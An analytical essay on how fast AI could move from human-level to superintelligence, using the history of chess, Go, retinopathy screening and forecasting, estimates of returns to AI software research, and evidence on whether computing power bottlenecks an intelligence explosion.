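Programs that look for diabetic eye disease started near the top of the human range. Johnson, in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*, uses a baseline of 14 specialists, who on average caught 82% of cases and correctly cleared 95% of healthy eyes. The first program, in 1996, caught 88% and cleared 84%. Google's 2016 program caught 97.5% and cleared 93.4%. Johnson estimates that crossing the human range took about ten years, although these two programs are twenty years apart. A program matching specialists in one study doesn't mean that such programs generally do. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic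 retinopathy* describes a comparison of seven algorithms on the same 311,604 images, in which most did no better than human graders.

### Forecasting

Metaculus has AI systems and ten professional forecasters predict the same events. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) scores a team of the ten best bots against the team of professionals. Zero means the two teams did equally well. The bots scored −17.7 and −20.0 in the first two quarters of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026. Chance could easily produce the last gap (p = 0.935), although four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot.

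AI forecasting has improved faster than Metaculus expected. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) published projections in which AI would pass professional forecasters by mid-2027. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that an AI won the platform's seasonal cup that September, and that a July analysis found AI level with "superforecasters", the most accurate human forecasters. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, written by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, describes cup results as closer to exhibition matches than to stringent tests. The parity also covers only ordinary questions about whether something will happen. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* cites experts who thought AI was still worse than top superforecasters on questions about what would happen if some other event came first.

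The year in the table covers only the last part of the passage, from well below the professionals to their level. The full passage through the human range took longer, but the scores don't show when AI first matched an ordinary person.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The same record can give very different durations, depending on the starting point. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old who had given it an 11-stone head start, and about twenty years later, in March 2016, AlphaGo beat the 18-time world champion Lee Sedol. But as late as September 2015 no program had beaten any professional in a fair game, and counting from then gives six months. Slate Star Codex had used both figures as evidence that AI moves quickly through the human range, before Grace's longer records suggested otherwise (*Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, 2017).

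Most of the 49 years in chess correspond to the period before AGI, so the relevant range for takeoff runs from a professional, rather than a beginner, to something much better than the best human. AI Impacts puts professional chess at a rating of about 2200. A straight line from 800 in 1957 to 2902 in 2006 crosses 2200 about 16 years before the end. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* gives the best home chess computer of 1984 a rating of 1631. A line from that point to the same end crosses 2200 about 12 years before the end.

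"Much better" here means a lead of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger player should win about 91% of the game points. Chess programs gained 43 Elo points a year between 1957 and 2006, and 47 a year from then until 2020, when the best had a rating of 3558. At the later pace, they needed about eight years to go from the highest human rating ever, 2882, to 400 points above it. They therefore took 20 to 24 years to go from professional level to much better than the best human.

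In Go it took about two. Winning 89 games out of 100 corresponds to a lead of some 360 points, so if the May 2017 version was merely Ke Jie's equal, the October version was already almost as far above him as the 400 points assumed for chess. AlphaGo's developers gained in five months what chess programs needed nearly eight years to gain. (Matches between versions of one program may exaggerate the difference that a human opponent would notice.)

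Some skills leave little room above the best human. Computer scientists showed in 2007 that perfect play by both sides in draughts leads to a draw, so no machine could reliably beat a human who never made a mistake. Forecasting may also have a limit, because some events are unpredictable in principle. In a 2010 study discussed in Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, prediction markets had errors only 3% smaller than those of simple statistical models for sports and 6% smaller for film revenues, so the markets may already have been close to the limit. The post nevertheless gives a probability of about 70% that AI will go far beyond the best humans at forecasting, partly because sports leagues deliberately match teams evenly, which makes results hard to predict.

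### Why some passages took decades

Part of the progress in computer chess came from faster hardware. The top home chess computer of 1984 ran at 4 MHz and the top program of 2005 at 1,200 MHz. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* attributes 30–50% of the progress to computing power and the rest to better algorithms. If those shares applied to the entire 49 years, better algorithms alone would have needed 70 to 98 years. This estimate is rough, because the experiment compared versions of a single program, Stockfish, from roughly one decade. But it shows that models of takeoff that hold computing power fixed should adjust the historical time upward.

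How quickly a system improves also depends on how easily it can practice. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, became better at chess than any human after three hours of training. When Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compared it with Waymo's driverless cars, the cars had been in development for 20 years and still couldn't offer rides on freeways or in snow. AlphaZero could play itself and learn the result at once, whereas Waymo had to test each stage on real roads. The three hours don't include the decades of human research that made AlphaZero possible, but they show that a single training run can cover the whole human range, in which case nobody gets to use the systems in between.

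The list of completed passages is also a biased sample. Second Thoughts' *AI is Racing Forward* argues that people mostly evaluate AI on tasks with clear right and wrong answers, which are also the easiest tasks to train it on. The table omits skills in which machines are still below the best humans, because those passages have no end date. AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* gives the example of handling physical objects, where robots were still at the low end of the human range. Leaving out such cases makes passages look shorter than they are. Machines also went through some skills, such as arithmetic, so quickly that nobody thinks of them as passages, which biases the sample in the other direction.

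### From one skill to all of them

Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of 'human-level'*, argues that if machines take a long time to pass through the human range in each skill, and do so at different times for different skills, then an AI that combines those skills shouldn't improve much more suddenly than machines do in each one. She adds that a more general method need not progress faster than a specialised one.

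Suppose that AGI arrives when the last skill reaches expert level, and superintelligence when the last skill gets far beyond the best human. The interval between them is then at least as long as the last skill to reach expert level takes to get from there to far above human, and at most as long as the slowest skill takes. If one skill goes from expert to far above human between years 0 and 20, and another between years 15 and 17, AGI arrives in year 15 and superintelligence in year 20. The interval is five years, although the skills took twenty years and two years. The average duration in the table is therefore not an estimate of the interval. The interval depends most on how long the late skills take, and by definition machines have not mastered those skills yet.

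Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) points out another consequence of a definition that requires every skill. Unless the skills that matter most for improving AI arrive last, AI could already have been doing AI research for years by the time it met the definition, so it might seem to "woosh" past human level.

That possibility is also the main reason to doubt the inference. Human researchers did the work in all of these cases. Rybka was better at chess than Kasparov, but that didn't help anyone write a better chess program, and progress after 2006 continued at almost the same rate as before. An AI that is better than humans at AI research would help to build better AI. The single-skill record contains no case of this feedback, so it can't show whether the feedback would be weak or strong. AI Impacts concedes that past crossing times are a weaker guide to the future if AI begins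 to improve itself.

The distance from human level to superintelligence may also not be a single quantity. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* observes that predictions of exponentially growing intelligence need a scale on which every mind can be placed. Chess has such a scale, but intelligence in general may not, since an AI can be far above humans at some tasks and below them at others.

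### The distance in doublings

The cases are more useful as evidence of how widely human ability varies. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, has argued that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is tiny compared with the gap between a mouse and a human, so AI that reached the ordinary person's level might pass Einstein's almost immediately. In chess, at least, the human range turned out to be wide. AI Impacts warns that a wide range doesn't show that better minds are hard to build, because harmful mutations and differences in training would spread people out either way. Similarly, breaking a random part can make a machine much worse even if the machine was easy to design. A reader's comment under Grace's article adds that the best chess players are both talented and highly trained, and that the gap due to talent alone could be small.

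According to Grace's figures, chess programs gained 30 to 60 Elo points from each doubling of hardware. Each doubling of the software level A is equivalent to a doubling of computing power, so gaining the 1,082 points from a professional's rating of 2200 to 400 points above the best human's would take roughly 18 to 36 doublings of A.

Human brains may scale better. Brain size has a correlation of about 1/3 with intelligence and varies between people by about 10%, so a brain of twice the average size would be about seven standard deviations above average in size and about two above average in intelligence. Grace very roughly converts that into 300 Elo points. If general AI scaled like this, and doubling a brain's size is comparable to doubling computing power, the same distance would take only about four doublings. The calculation assumes that bigger brains cause higher intelligence and that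 the relationship holds far outside the range of actual brains.

With a first doubling of 4.5 months, as before, the predicted times are:

| Distance | Exponent 0.39 | Exponent 0 | Exponent −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 doublings | 13 months | 18 months | 22 months |
| 18 doublings | 19 months | 81 months | 28 years |
| 36 doublings | 19 months | 162 months | 368 years |

The ninefold disagreement about distance thus changes the predicted length of takeoff by half a year at an exponent of 0.39 and by centuries at −0.2. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) asked each side of the takeoff debate to write down its curve of returns on investment, so that the historical record could prove some of the curves wrong. On these figures, the history of chess could undermine a prediction of a short takeoff that relies on the distance being small, but would do little to weaken one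 that relies on the exponent being well above zero.

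## Returns to research estimated from the history of AI software

An acceleration exponent above zero requires returns to research, r, above 1. Most of the direct evidence on r comes from the history of software. Researchers estimate λ and β by fitting the standard equation to records of research effort, E, and the software level, A. For a period of steady growth, they can instead calculate r directly by dividing the growth rate of A by the growth rate of E.

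When growth isn't steady, the shortcut errs in a predictable direction. Taking the logarithm of the standard equation and differentiating it gives

s = λ × g_E − β × g_A

where g_E and g_A are the growth rates of effort and of A, and s is the percentage rate at which g_A is itself changing. Setting s to zero gives the shortcut. In general,

r = g_A / g_E + s / (β × g_E)

If progress is slowing down, s is negative and the shortcut overstates r. If progress is speeding up, the shortcut understates it.

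### The American economy and a chess program

The best-known estimates come from outside AI. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with results in the whole American economy and in fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development. They found that it took more and more researchers to sustain the same percentage growth. For the whole economy, they measured A by total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital. This productivity grew by 1.41% a year from 1948 to 2014, while research effort grew by 5.15%, so the shortcut gives an r of about 0.27. Their own figure, which assumes λ = 1, is 0.32. If r were that low for AI software, fully automated research would slow down sharply.

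Erdil and colleagues reanalysed these data with a version of the equation that includes random shocks, and got an r of about 0.25. But they could not show that research effort had made any difference to productivity (p = 0.13). When they refitted the model to 100 resampled versions of the data, six of the fits had a negative λ, which would mean that hiring researchers slows progress. λ is hard to estimate because effort and productivity rose together, with a correlation of 0.974. This makes the 66 years of data worth only about three independent observations for separating λ from β. The ratio r is estimated more precisely, with a standard error of only 0.06 among the fits with a positive λ.

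Stockfish, a free chess program, has a much more useful history. Its developers test proposed changes on a network of donated computers, and the public record of tests per day provides a measure of effort that rises and falls. Erdil and colleagues compared this measure with 255 observations of the program's strength between 2013 and 2024. They estimated λ at 0.39, β at 0.48 and r at 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15 for r. This time, effort made a statistically significant difference (p = 0.004). The researchers also fitted the equation to the first 80% of the record, with and without an effect of effort, and tested both versions on the rest. The later data were about 16 times more probable under the version that included effort. The check was not quite blind, because they chose the 80% mark so that the first part would include a jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted a small neural network.

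The shortcut would have given an r of about 2.4, almost three times the fitted value, because Stockfish's efficiency grew by 55% a year and its testing by 23%. With the fitted exponents, s is 0.39 × 23% − 0.48 × 55%, or about −17% a year. The fit therefore implies that the growth rate of Stockfish's efficiency was falling by about a sixth each year. It also implies that 23% more testing a year could support only about 19% growth in the long run, whereas the shortcut treats the whole 55% as sustainable.

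The fitted value is also uncertain because it depends on how chess ratings are converted into a software level. Erdil and colleagues counted every 99 Elo points as a doubling of efficiency, on the advice of a major contributor to Stockfish. Grace's figures for older programs were 30 to 60 points per doubling of hardware. At 60 points, the same improvement in rating amounts to 1.65 times as many doublings, which multiplies r by 1.65 and raises the estimate for Stockfish from 0.83 to 1.36, across the threshold. The 99-point figure may well be right for Stockfish, since matches between versions of one program can exaggerate differences in rating.

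Progress may also drive effort, since volunteers might donate more computer time when the program is improving quickly. Economists usually deal with this by finding something that affects progress only by changing effort, but Erdil and colleagues found nothing suitable.

### AI research, with one observation per field

Records of AI software are much sparser. Erdil and colleagues had only an average rate of improvement for each of two fields of AI and two older kinds of software, which they compared with the number of people publishing papers on that subject.

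| Field | Period | A doubles every | Shortcut r | Estimated r (90% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.45 | 1.44 (0.82 to 2.42) |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.66 | 1.58 (0.46 to 3.67) |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 4.17 | 3.54 (1.28 to 6.90) |
| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.51 | 1.08 (0.25 to 3.10) |

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and A is higher when the system needs less practice. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, and linear programming finds the best plan under a set of constraints.

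One observation isn't enough to determine several unknown constants, so Erdil and colleagues started with a very broad range of possible values, with 90% of the probability for r between about 0.03 and 37, and used the observation to narrow it. In every field, the resulting median lies between the starting median of 1 and the shortcut's answer. The resulting intervals are much narrower than the starting range, but they are valid only if the equation is right, and one observation isn't enough to test that.

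Some of the observations are rough. The doubling time for SAT solvers is based on a statement in another paper's abstract that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware, combined with the usual assumption that hardware efficiency doubles every two years. The high r for SAT solvers is also due in large part to slow growth in the number of authors. The figures in the table imply that this number grew by about 9% a year for SAT solvers, compared with almost 90% a year for computer vision.

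Shah and colleagues concluded from this work that returns might be high enough for software to improve hyperbolically. They called the evidence inconclusive but thought it was enough reason to prepare for the possibility.

In 2025, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill made similar estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, again measuring effort by counting authors of papers. According to Chan and colleagues, their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9, with 90% intervals of 0.73 to 2.09 for computer vision, 0.38 to 2.71 for reinforcement learning and 1.07 to 3.21 for language models. Only the interval for language models is entirely above 1. The three estimates share a method and a measure of effort, so any bias in counting authors probably affects all of them.

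The separate exponents are far less certain than the ratio. Chan and colleagues' estimate of 17 months for nine doublings uses Ho and Whitfill's average λ of 1.40, which is implausibly high. Erdil and colleagues estimated a similar median for computer vision, 1.41, with a 90% interval from 0.29 to 6.02. The data therefore provide almost no evidence on whether λ is above or below 1, and the median mostly reflects the starting assumptions. Erdil and colleagues also cite a review of many economic studies that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort, which would put λ well below 1.

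### Counting research effort

Counting authors measures research effort poorly if a field borrows ideas from other fields. Language models rely on the Transformer, a neural network design whose residual connections (links that let a signal skip a layer) came from computer vision. A count of language researchers leaves out the people who developed those connections. Bloom and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to include the falling price of artificial light. Light became cheaper through research on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, and they dropped the case because they didn't know how to add up all the relevant work.

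The bias can be large in a young field. Suppose that A rises eightfold in three years while the number of specialists grows from 100 to 800. Over the same period, 1,000 people in neighbouring fields, who contribute just as much, grow by 10% a year to 1,331. If we count only the specialists, effort also rose eightfold and r is 1. If we count everyone, effort rose 1.9-fold and r is about 3.1. Erdil and colleagues note that narrow measures often grow much faster than broad ones when a field is new, because they start from a low base. Most of AI has been in this position over the last fifteen years, so leaving out neighbouring fields has probably biased estimates of r downward. Counting too many unrelated researchers would bias them upward.

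Other omissions push the estimates upward. The counts leave out company researchers who don't publish and the computing power used for experiments, both of which have grown quickly. This makes the counted researchers look more productive than they were. Cunningham and colleagues, who used the research inputs of AI companies instead of counting authors, estimated an r of only 1. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) shows that even a correct r above 1 is enough for an explosion only if researchers can readily substitute for computing power.

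Spending is also an imperfect measure of research input. When a field already employs most of the suitable people, some of the money from doubling its budget goes to higher salaries, and the new recruits may be less productive than the existing researchers. Bloom and colleagues corrected for higher salaries by dividing spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. However, a graduate in 1949 does not represent the same amount of research input as a graduate in 2014.

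### How fast AI software improves

The growth of A, the other term in the ratio, is just as uncertain. For language models, one way to estimate it is to pick a level of ability, find the models that reached it, and see how fast the computing power needed to train them fell. The alternative is to fit a statistical model that relates ability to computing power and date. Anson Ho compared the published estimates in a 2026 newsletter for the research organisation Epoch AI.

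A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues estimated that software efficiency in the first phase of training grew 3× a year, with a 95% interval from 1.5× to 64×. A statistical estimate by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker in 2025 was also 3×, with an interval from 2× to 40×. Another 2025 study by Ho and colleagues found 6×, 10× or 20×, depending on the method. The 6× estimate is close to the rate Chan and colleagues use, a doubling every 4.5 months, or about 6.3× a year. Ho's best guess for all phases of training is now 10× a year, with an 80% interval from 2× to 50×.

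These studies have little data because companies often keep secret how much computing power went into a model, and models soon reach the top score on most tests of ability. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training computation. If efficiency improved that much every month, it would improve by a factor of 5¹², or about 244 million, in a year. Statistical models avoid such absurd results but rely on strong assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that all developers had equally good software at any given time. Whitfill has argued that this could bias the result in either direction, and that the true growth rate might be as little as a ninth of the estimate.

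The estimates of r for language models depend on the figure of 3× a year, which Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson pointed out was conservative in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Because growth rates are logarithmic, raising the figure to 10× would multiply the shortcut's r by 2.1, from 1.9 to about 4. This correction holds only if software improved tenfold a year over the period covered by the author counts. Ho isn't sure that it did, since progress may have sped up with the recent emphasis on the later phases of training.

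Some of the highest figures measure how quickly developers can catch up with an existing model. In 2025 Aaron Scher, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, got a median of 16× a year, and his overall guess was 20×, with an 80% interval from 2× to 200×. Catching up is easier than moving ahead, partly because a developer can train a small model on the output of a larger one, which is called distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of BERT's abilities with 3% of the training computation, not counting the computation needed to train BERT first. A developer can't distil a model that nobody has built yet, so catch-up progress overstates how fast leading developers would advance if their computing power stopped growing.

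Existing estimates of r use training efficiency, but an intelligence explosion would also depend on how many automated researchers a company can run, and therefore on how much computation each one uses while working. Chan and colleagues cite a study in which the price of running a language model at a fixed level of ability fell by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, partly because hardware became cheaper. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a post revised in February 2026, cites a much lower estimate, a factor of about 3 a year, which excludes the effects of falling hardware prices and competition. Nobody knows whether returns to research are the same for running models as for training them.

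### Algorithms, data and scale

The post argues that algorithms have not improved exponentially at anything close to the usual estimated rates. It estimates that better core learning methods have probably produced less than a tenfold gain since 2018, or about 30% a year, excluding the Transformer and the later correction to how developers divided computing power between model size and training data. Its author had no experience training language models and invited corrections.

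The post tests this account on nanochat, a recent model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge questions. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and nanochat cost $73 seven years later, about 600 times less. The post suggests that cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning methods for 5, software tuned to the hardware for 2.5 and better training data for 8. These factors are guesses chosen to multiply to 600, so the comparison shows only that the account is possible, but it illustrates how a large overall improvement could include a modest contribution from learning methods.

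According to Epoch AI's newsletter, too, better data may account for most of the measured progress. Developers used to train on text scraped from the web with little filtering. They now filter it heavily, generate synthetic text for particular skills and spend billions of dollars a year on data. Ho is not convinced that better data explains all of the progress, because some studies that tried to exclude models trained on synthetic data still found very fast progress.

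Better data improves software, so the measure of effort used to estimate r should include the work of producing that data. If developers paid human experts to write examples, a count of authors omits those experts and credits their work to researchers. During a takeoff, automated researchers might produce comparable data, particularly for tasks that a computer can grade. They would have more trouble where good data requires human experience or slow physical experiments. A historical r that includes gains from purchased data could therefore be too high for some kinds of ability.

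Scale may explain much of the rest. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, a 2025 study that the newsletter describes, compared a modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older type of neural network. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient in a training run of 10¹⁵ operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. Extrapolating the trend to 10²³ operations gives a more than 20,000-fold gain in efficiency, most of it from the Transformer and the corrected balance between model size and data. A developer who adopted the Transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would appear, by the usual measure, to have made years of algorithmic progress. This source of measured progress would disappear if the stock of chips were fixed.

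The study's experiments stopped at 10¹⁸ operations, so its largest number required extrapolating across five powers of ten. Its reconstruction also yields a gain of only 2.2× a year, well below Ho's best guess. Models have also kept improving recently without much growth in training computation, and better data seems a more natural explanation for that.

The next table applies the shortcut to a range of these rates. Effort that doubles every year roughly matches the growth in the number of computer vision authors, and effort that triples every year is what Cunningham and colleagues assume for AI companies.

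| Yearly gain in A | Basis | r if effort doubles yearly | r if effort triples yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | Core learning methods only | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 2.2× | Reconstruction from small experiments | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 6.3× | Doubling every 4.5 months | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 10× | Ho's best guess | 3.3 | 2.1 |
| 16× | Scher's median for catching up | 4.0 | 2.5 |

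The first row is too pessimistic because it removes data and tuning from A but still counts the people who work on them as effort. A consistent estimate would require the number of researchers who worked on each. Even without that row, r ranges from 0.7 to 4, a wider spread than most published intervals for any one field of AI. More careful statistics can't remove this disagreement, because it is about which quantities should go into the equation.

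The true value of r could be higher than the usual estimates, most of which leave out gains from later phases of training and from better tools for the model. Chan and colleagues add that even a very large number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius. If so, an improvement in ability could be worth more than the proportional increase in the number of researchers that the equation treats as equivalent.

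### One r, several lengths of takeoff

Even an exact value of r would not determine the length of takeoff, because λ and β can't be estimated separately from steady growth. If r is 1.5 and the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 20 months with λ = 0.9 and β = 0.6, but about 31 months with λ = 0.3 and β = 0.2.

Modellers who start from the same evidence can therefore make quite different predictions. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation would affect the economy, takes an r of 1.25 from Erdil and colleagues' results, sets λ at 0.4, and calculates β as 0.4 / 1.25 = 0.32. In the same nine-doubling calculation, these values give about 33 months, almost twice Chan and colleagues' 17. Most of the gap comes from λ, since raising *GATE*'s r to Chan and colleagues' 1.39 while keeping λ at 0.4 shortens the time only to about 30 months.

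Uncertainty about r has a lopsided effect. The next table converts Ho and Whitfill's three intervals into times for the same nine doublings.

| 90% interval for r | Time if λ = 1 | Time if λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.73 to 2.09 | 14 to 142 months | 27 to 56 months |
| 0.38 to 2.71 | 12 months to 4,700 years | 25 to 225 months |
| 1.07 to 3.21 | 12 to 34 months | 24 to 38 months |

The short ends of these ranges depend mainly on λ. For a given λ, the short ends differ by no more than three months, even though the upper limits for r run from 2.09 to 3.21. The long ends depend heavily on how far r might fall below 1. Better evidence on r would therefore help most in judging whether progress might fizzle out. Someone who already believes r is well above 1 would learn more about the length of takeoff from an estimate of λ.

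An abrupt change in research effort would make it possible to estimate λ and β separately. Suppose A has been tripling every year and a field suddenly doubles its effort. The growth rate is multiplied by 2^λ, so A would at first grow almost 8× a year if λ = 0.9 and about 4× if λ = 0.3. If the field instead held effort constant, growth would slow only as improvements got harder to find, so the slowdown could be used to estimate β. After a year, growth would have fallen from 3× a year to 1.9× if β = 0.6 and to 2.5× if β = 0.2.

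Present estimates of AI's rate of improvement are too imprecise to show the difference after a freeze in research effort, and may be too imprecise to show it after a doubling. The change in effort would also need a cause unrelated to the field's prospects, such as a funding cut made for other reasons. If companies hire because they foresee a run of easy discoveries, the faster progress that follows would make λ look larger than it is.

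## Whether software progress needs more computing power

Even with returns to research above 1, progress accelerates only if a growing automated workforce can keep making good use of a fixed stock of chips. Researchers have to test most ideas for improving AI, and each test uses chips, so beyond some point extra researchers may achieve nothing without extra chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the research organisation Forethought counts this among the strongest objections to an intelligence explosion driven by software alone.

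How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution between research labour and computing power, written σ (sigma). Suppose that computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to researchers. A company that keeps its costs as low as possible then raises its ratio of computing power to researchers by σ per cent. Economists call the two inputs substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1. A common formula combines them with a constant σ:

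E = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

Here E is research effort, as in the standard equation; K is the computing power available for experiments; L is research labour; and γ is the weight on computing power.

If γ = ½ and labour and computing power both start at one unit, effort is also one unit. If labour then rises to 100 while computing power stays at 1, the increase in effort depends on σ. With σ = 2, the exponents inside the brackets are ½, so effort rises to (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30. With σ = 0.5, the exponents are −1, so effort rises only to 1 / (½ + ½ × 1/100), or about 1.98, and no amount of extra labour could raise it above 2.

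The table extends the example to other values of σ. Its last column repeats the nine-doubling calculation with a first doubling of 4.5 months, λ = 1 and β = 0.72. With these values, the nine doublings would take 21 months if computing power didn't matter.

| σ | Effort with 100 times the labour | Effort with unlimited labour | Time for nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 35 | unlimited | 36 months |
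| 1 | 10 | unlimited | 80 months |
| 0.89 | 7.3 | 325 | 105 months |
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 | 31 years |

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu derive the conditions for lasting acceleration in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* If σ is above 1, λ must exceed β, as usual. If σ equals 1, only labour's share of the effect counts, so (1−γ) × λ must exceed β. With equal weights, this requires r to be above 2 rather than 1. If σ is below 1, effort has a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if β is negative, meaning that improvements get easier to find as software gets better. In that case a human team of constant size would already produce an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

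These conditions describe the long run, but the distance to superintelligence may be too short for the long run to matter. At σ = 0.89, effort can still grow 325-fold before it reaches the ceiling, so nine doublings take only about a third longer than at σ = 1. At σ = 2.58, growth slows a little during the first two doublings, then speeds up as labour accounts for more of the total. An early slowdown therefore wouldn't prove that computing power had become a lasting constraint.

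### What AI companies bought

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the purchases of four AI companies: DeepMind from 2014 to 2024, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023. If a company buys the cheapest mix of inputs for the research it wants to do, its choices satisfy

ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p)

where w is the wage and p the price of a unit of computing. Suppose that computing becomes ten times cheaper while wages stay the same. At σ = 0.5 a company would use about three times as much computing per employee, so it would spend a smaller part of its budget on computing than before. At σ = 2.58 it would use about 380 times as much, and spending on computing would rise 38-fold relative to wages.

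Computing became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies shifted their spending towards it. The estimate is therefore high, at σ = 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34 (0.66 after allowing for errors in the data). On this evidence, a large automated workforce could make a lot of software progress with a fixed stock of chips.

However, an experiment that was informative for a small model may tell researchers little about one a thousand times larger. Whitfill and Wu therefore also tried a model in which research needs experiments close in size to the largest training runs. In place of K it uses the number of such experiments that a company can afford, which is proportional to K/T, where T is the computing power that goes into training. The equation becomes

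ln(K/L) = constant + σ × ln(w/p) + (1−σ) × ln T

This time the estimate of σ was −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without extra experiments.

The two models give opposite answers from the same spending. A unit of computing got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. In the baseline model, companies were spending more on an input as it got cheaper, which is how buyers treat substitutes. In the frontier-experiments model, they were spending more even as the price of the input rose, as buyers do when they can't manage without it.

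The data can't settle which model is right because they contain no separate measurements of computing power for research. Whitfill and Wu took one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024, and applied that ratio to every company and year. They acknowledge that this treats the number of frontier experiments as constant and could make the second estimate badly wrong. The fixed ratio also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, since research compute is always set to a third of it. Combining those terms leaves a regression of staff numbers on relative prices and training compute, so the value of −0.10 means only that staff numbers hardly moved with relative prices when training compute was held fixed.

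This also weakens one of their arguments against the baseline model. They reason that if the model were correct, adding training compute to the equation should leave the estimate of σ unchanged, whereas it fell sharply. But training compute is part of the outcome that the equation is supposed to explain, so controlling for it can change the estimate even if the baseline model is correct.

The assumed ratio may also be far off. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs, a ratio of nine to one rather than the assumed one to three. Some of the difference may come from how training is defined. A constant error would not affect the result, because the method uses only changes in the ratio of inputs, but nobody outside the companies knows whether the error was constant.

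### How much four companies can show

The tables report 27 company-years, although the years listed for the four companies add up to 25. The data contain less information than either number suggests, because the companies rent similar chips in the same market and so faced roughly the same fall in prices. In effect, the data cover a single decade-long decline in the price of computing, and most of the observations come from DeepMind and OpenAI. The standard errors allow for related observations within each company, but that correction is unreliable with only four companies.

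The baseline estimate is sensitive to some choices of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers σ to 1.49, with a standard error of 0.67, so the true value could be above or below 1. Calculating computing prices differently gives 0.89, with a standard error of 0.10. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, while the baseline is above it. In the example above, replacing 2.58 with 0.89 increases the time needed for nine doublings from three years to almost nine.

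The method also needs price changes that are unrelated to other reasons for buying computing power. Over the same decade, AI companies learned that larger models performed better and raised money from investors to build them. They would probably have bought more computing power per employee even if prices had stayed the same. The regression attributes the whole increase to cheaper computing, which pushes the baseline σ upwards. Wages have a similar problem, because the companies compete for the same few researchers and bid up their pay when research becomes more valuable.

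To deal with this, the study repeats the estimates using only the part of the relative price that moves with local wages for skilled workers in general. It assumes that one company's research methods don't affect wages across a whole region. The results barely change, at 2.77 and 0.13. But the correction doesn't account for the belief that larger scale brings better results, which spread during a decade of rising wages. Randomly allocating computing power to research teams would avoid the problem.

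Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. Chan and colleagues describe the evidence on computing as mixed. They say the available data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs, but that it is unclear whether they do. The study narrows the disagreement to a specific technical question, but it does not provide a value of σ reliable enough to use in a takeoff model.

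### Improvements that worked better at scale

Past improvements provide some evidence on whether research needs large experiments. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) replaced the components of a small modern Transformer one at a time with older versions and measured how much more computation the model needed to predict text equally well. Most individual changes made less than a twofold difference. Together, all the improvements since the LSTM that they tested gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the separate gains. Even with generous allowances for data and other improvements that they didn't test, the total at small scale was under 100-fold, compared with a widely used estimate of 22,000-fold for 2012 to 2023.

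They trace most of the difference to the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, which grows with scale. A model's prediction error, excluding the part that no model can remove, falls as a power of its training computation. The exponent was −0.093 for the Transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM. At equal error, the ratio of the LSTM's computation to the Transformer's therefore grows as the LSTM's computation to the power 1 − 0.067/0.093, or about 0.28.

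The revised version of the study, extended to the training runs of 2023, accounts for a 3,360-fold gain. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes 3.7. Both changes matter more at larger scale. Improvements that help equally at any scale contribute the remaining factor of 2.6. The total is still an extrapolation from small models, and changing the difference between the exponents by a quarter in either direction gives totals from 485 to 35,860. In all these variants, however, the two scale-dependent changes account for most of the gain.

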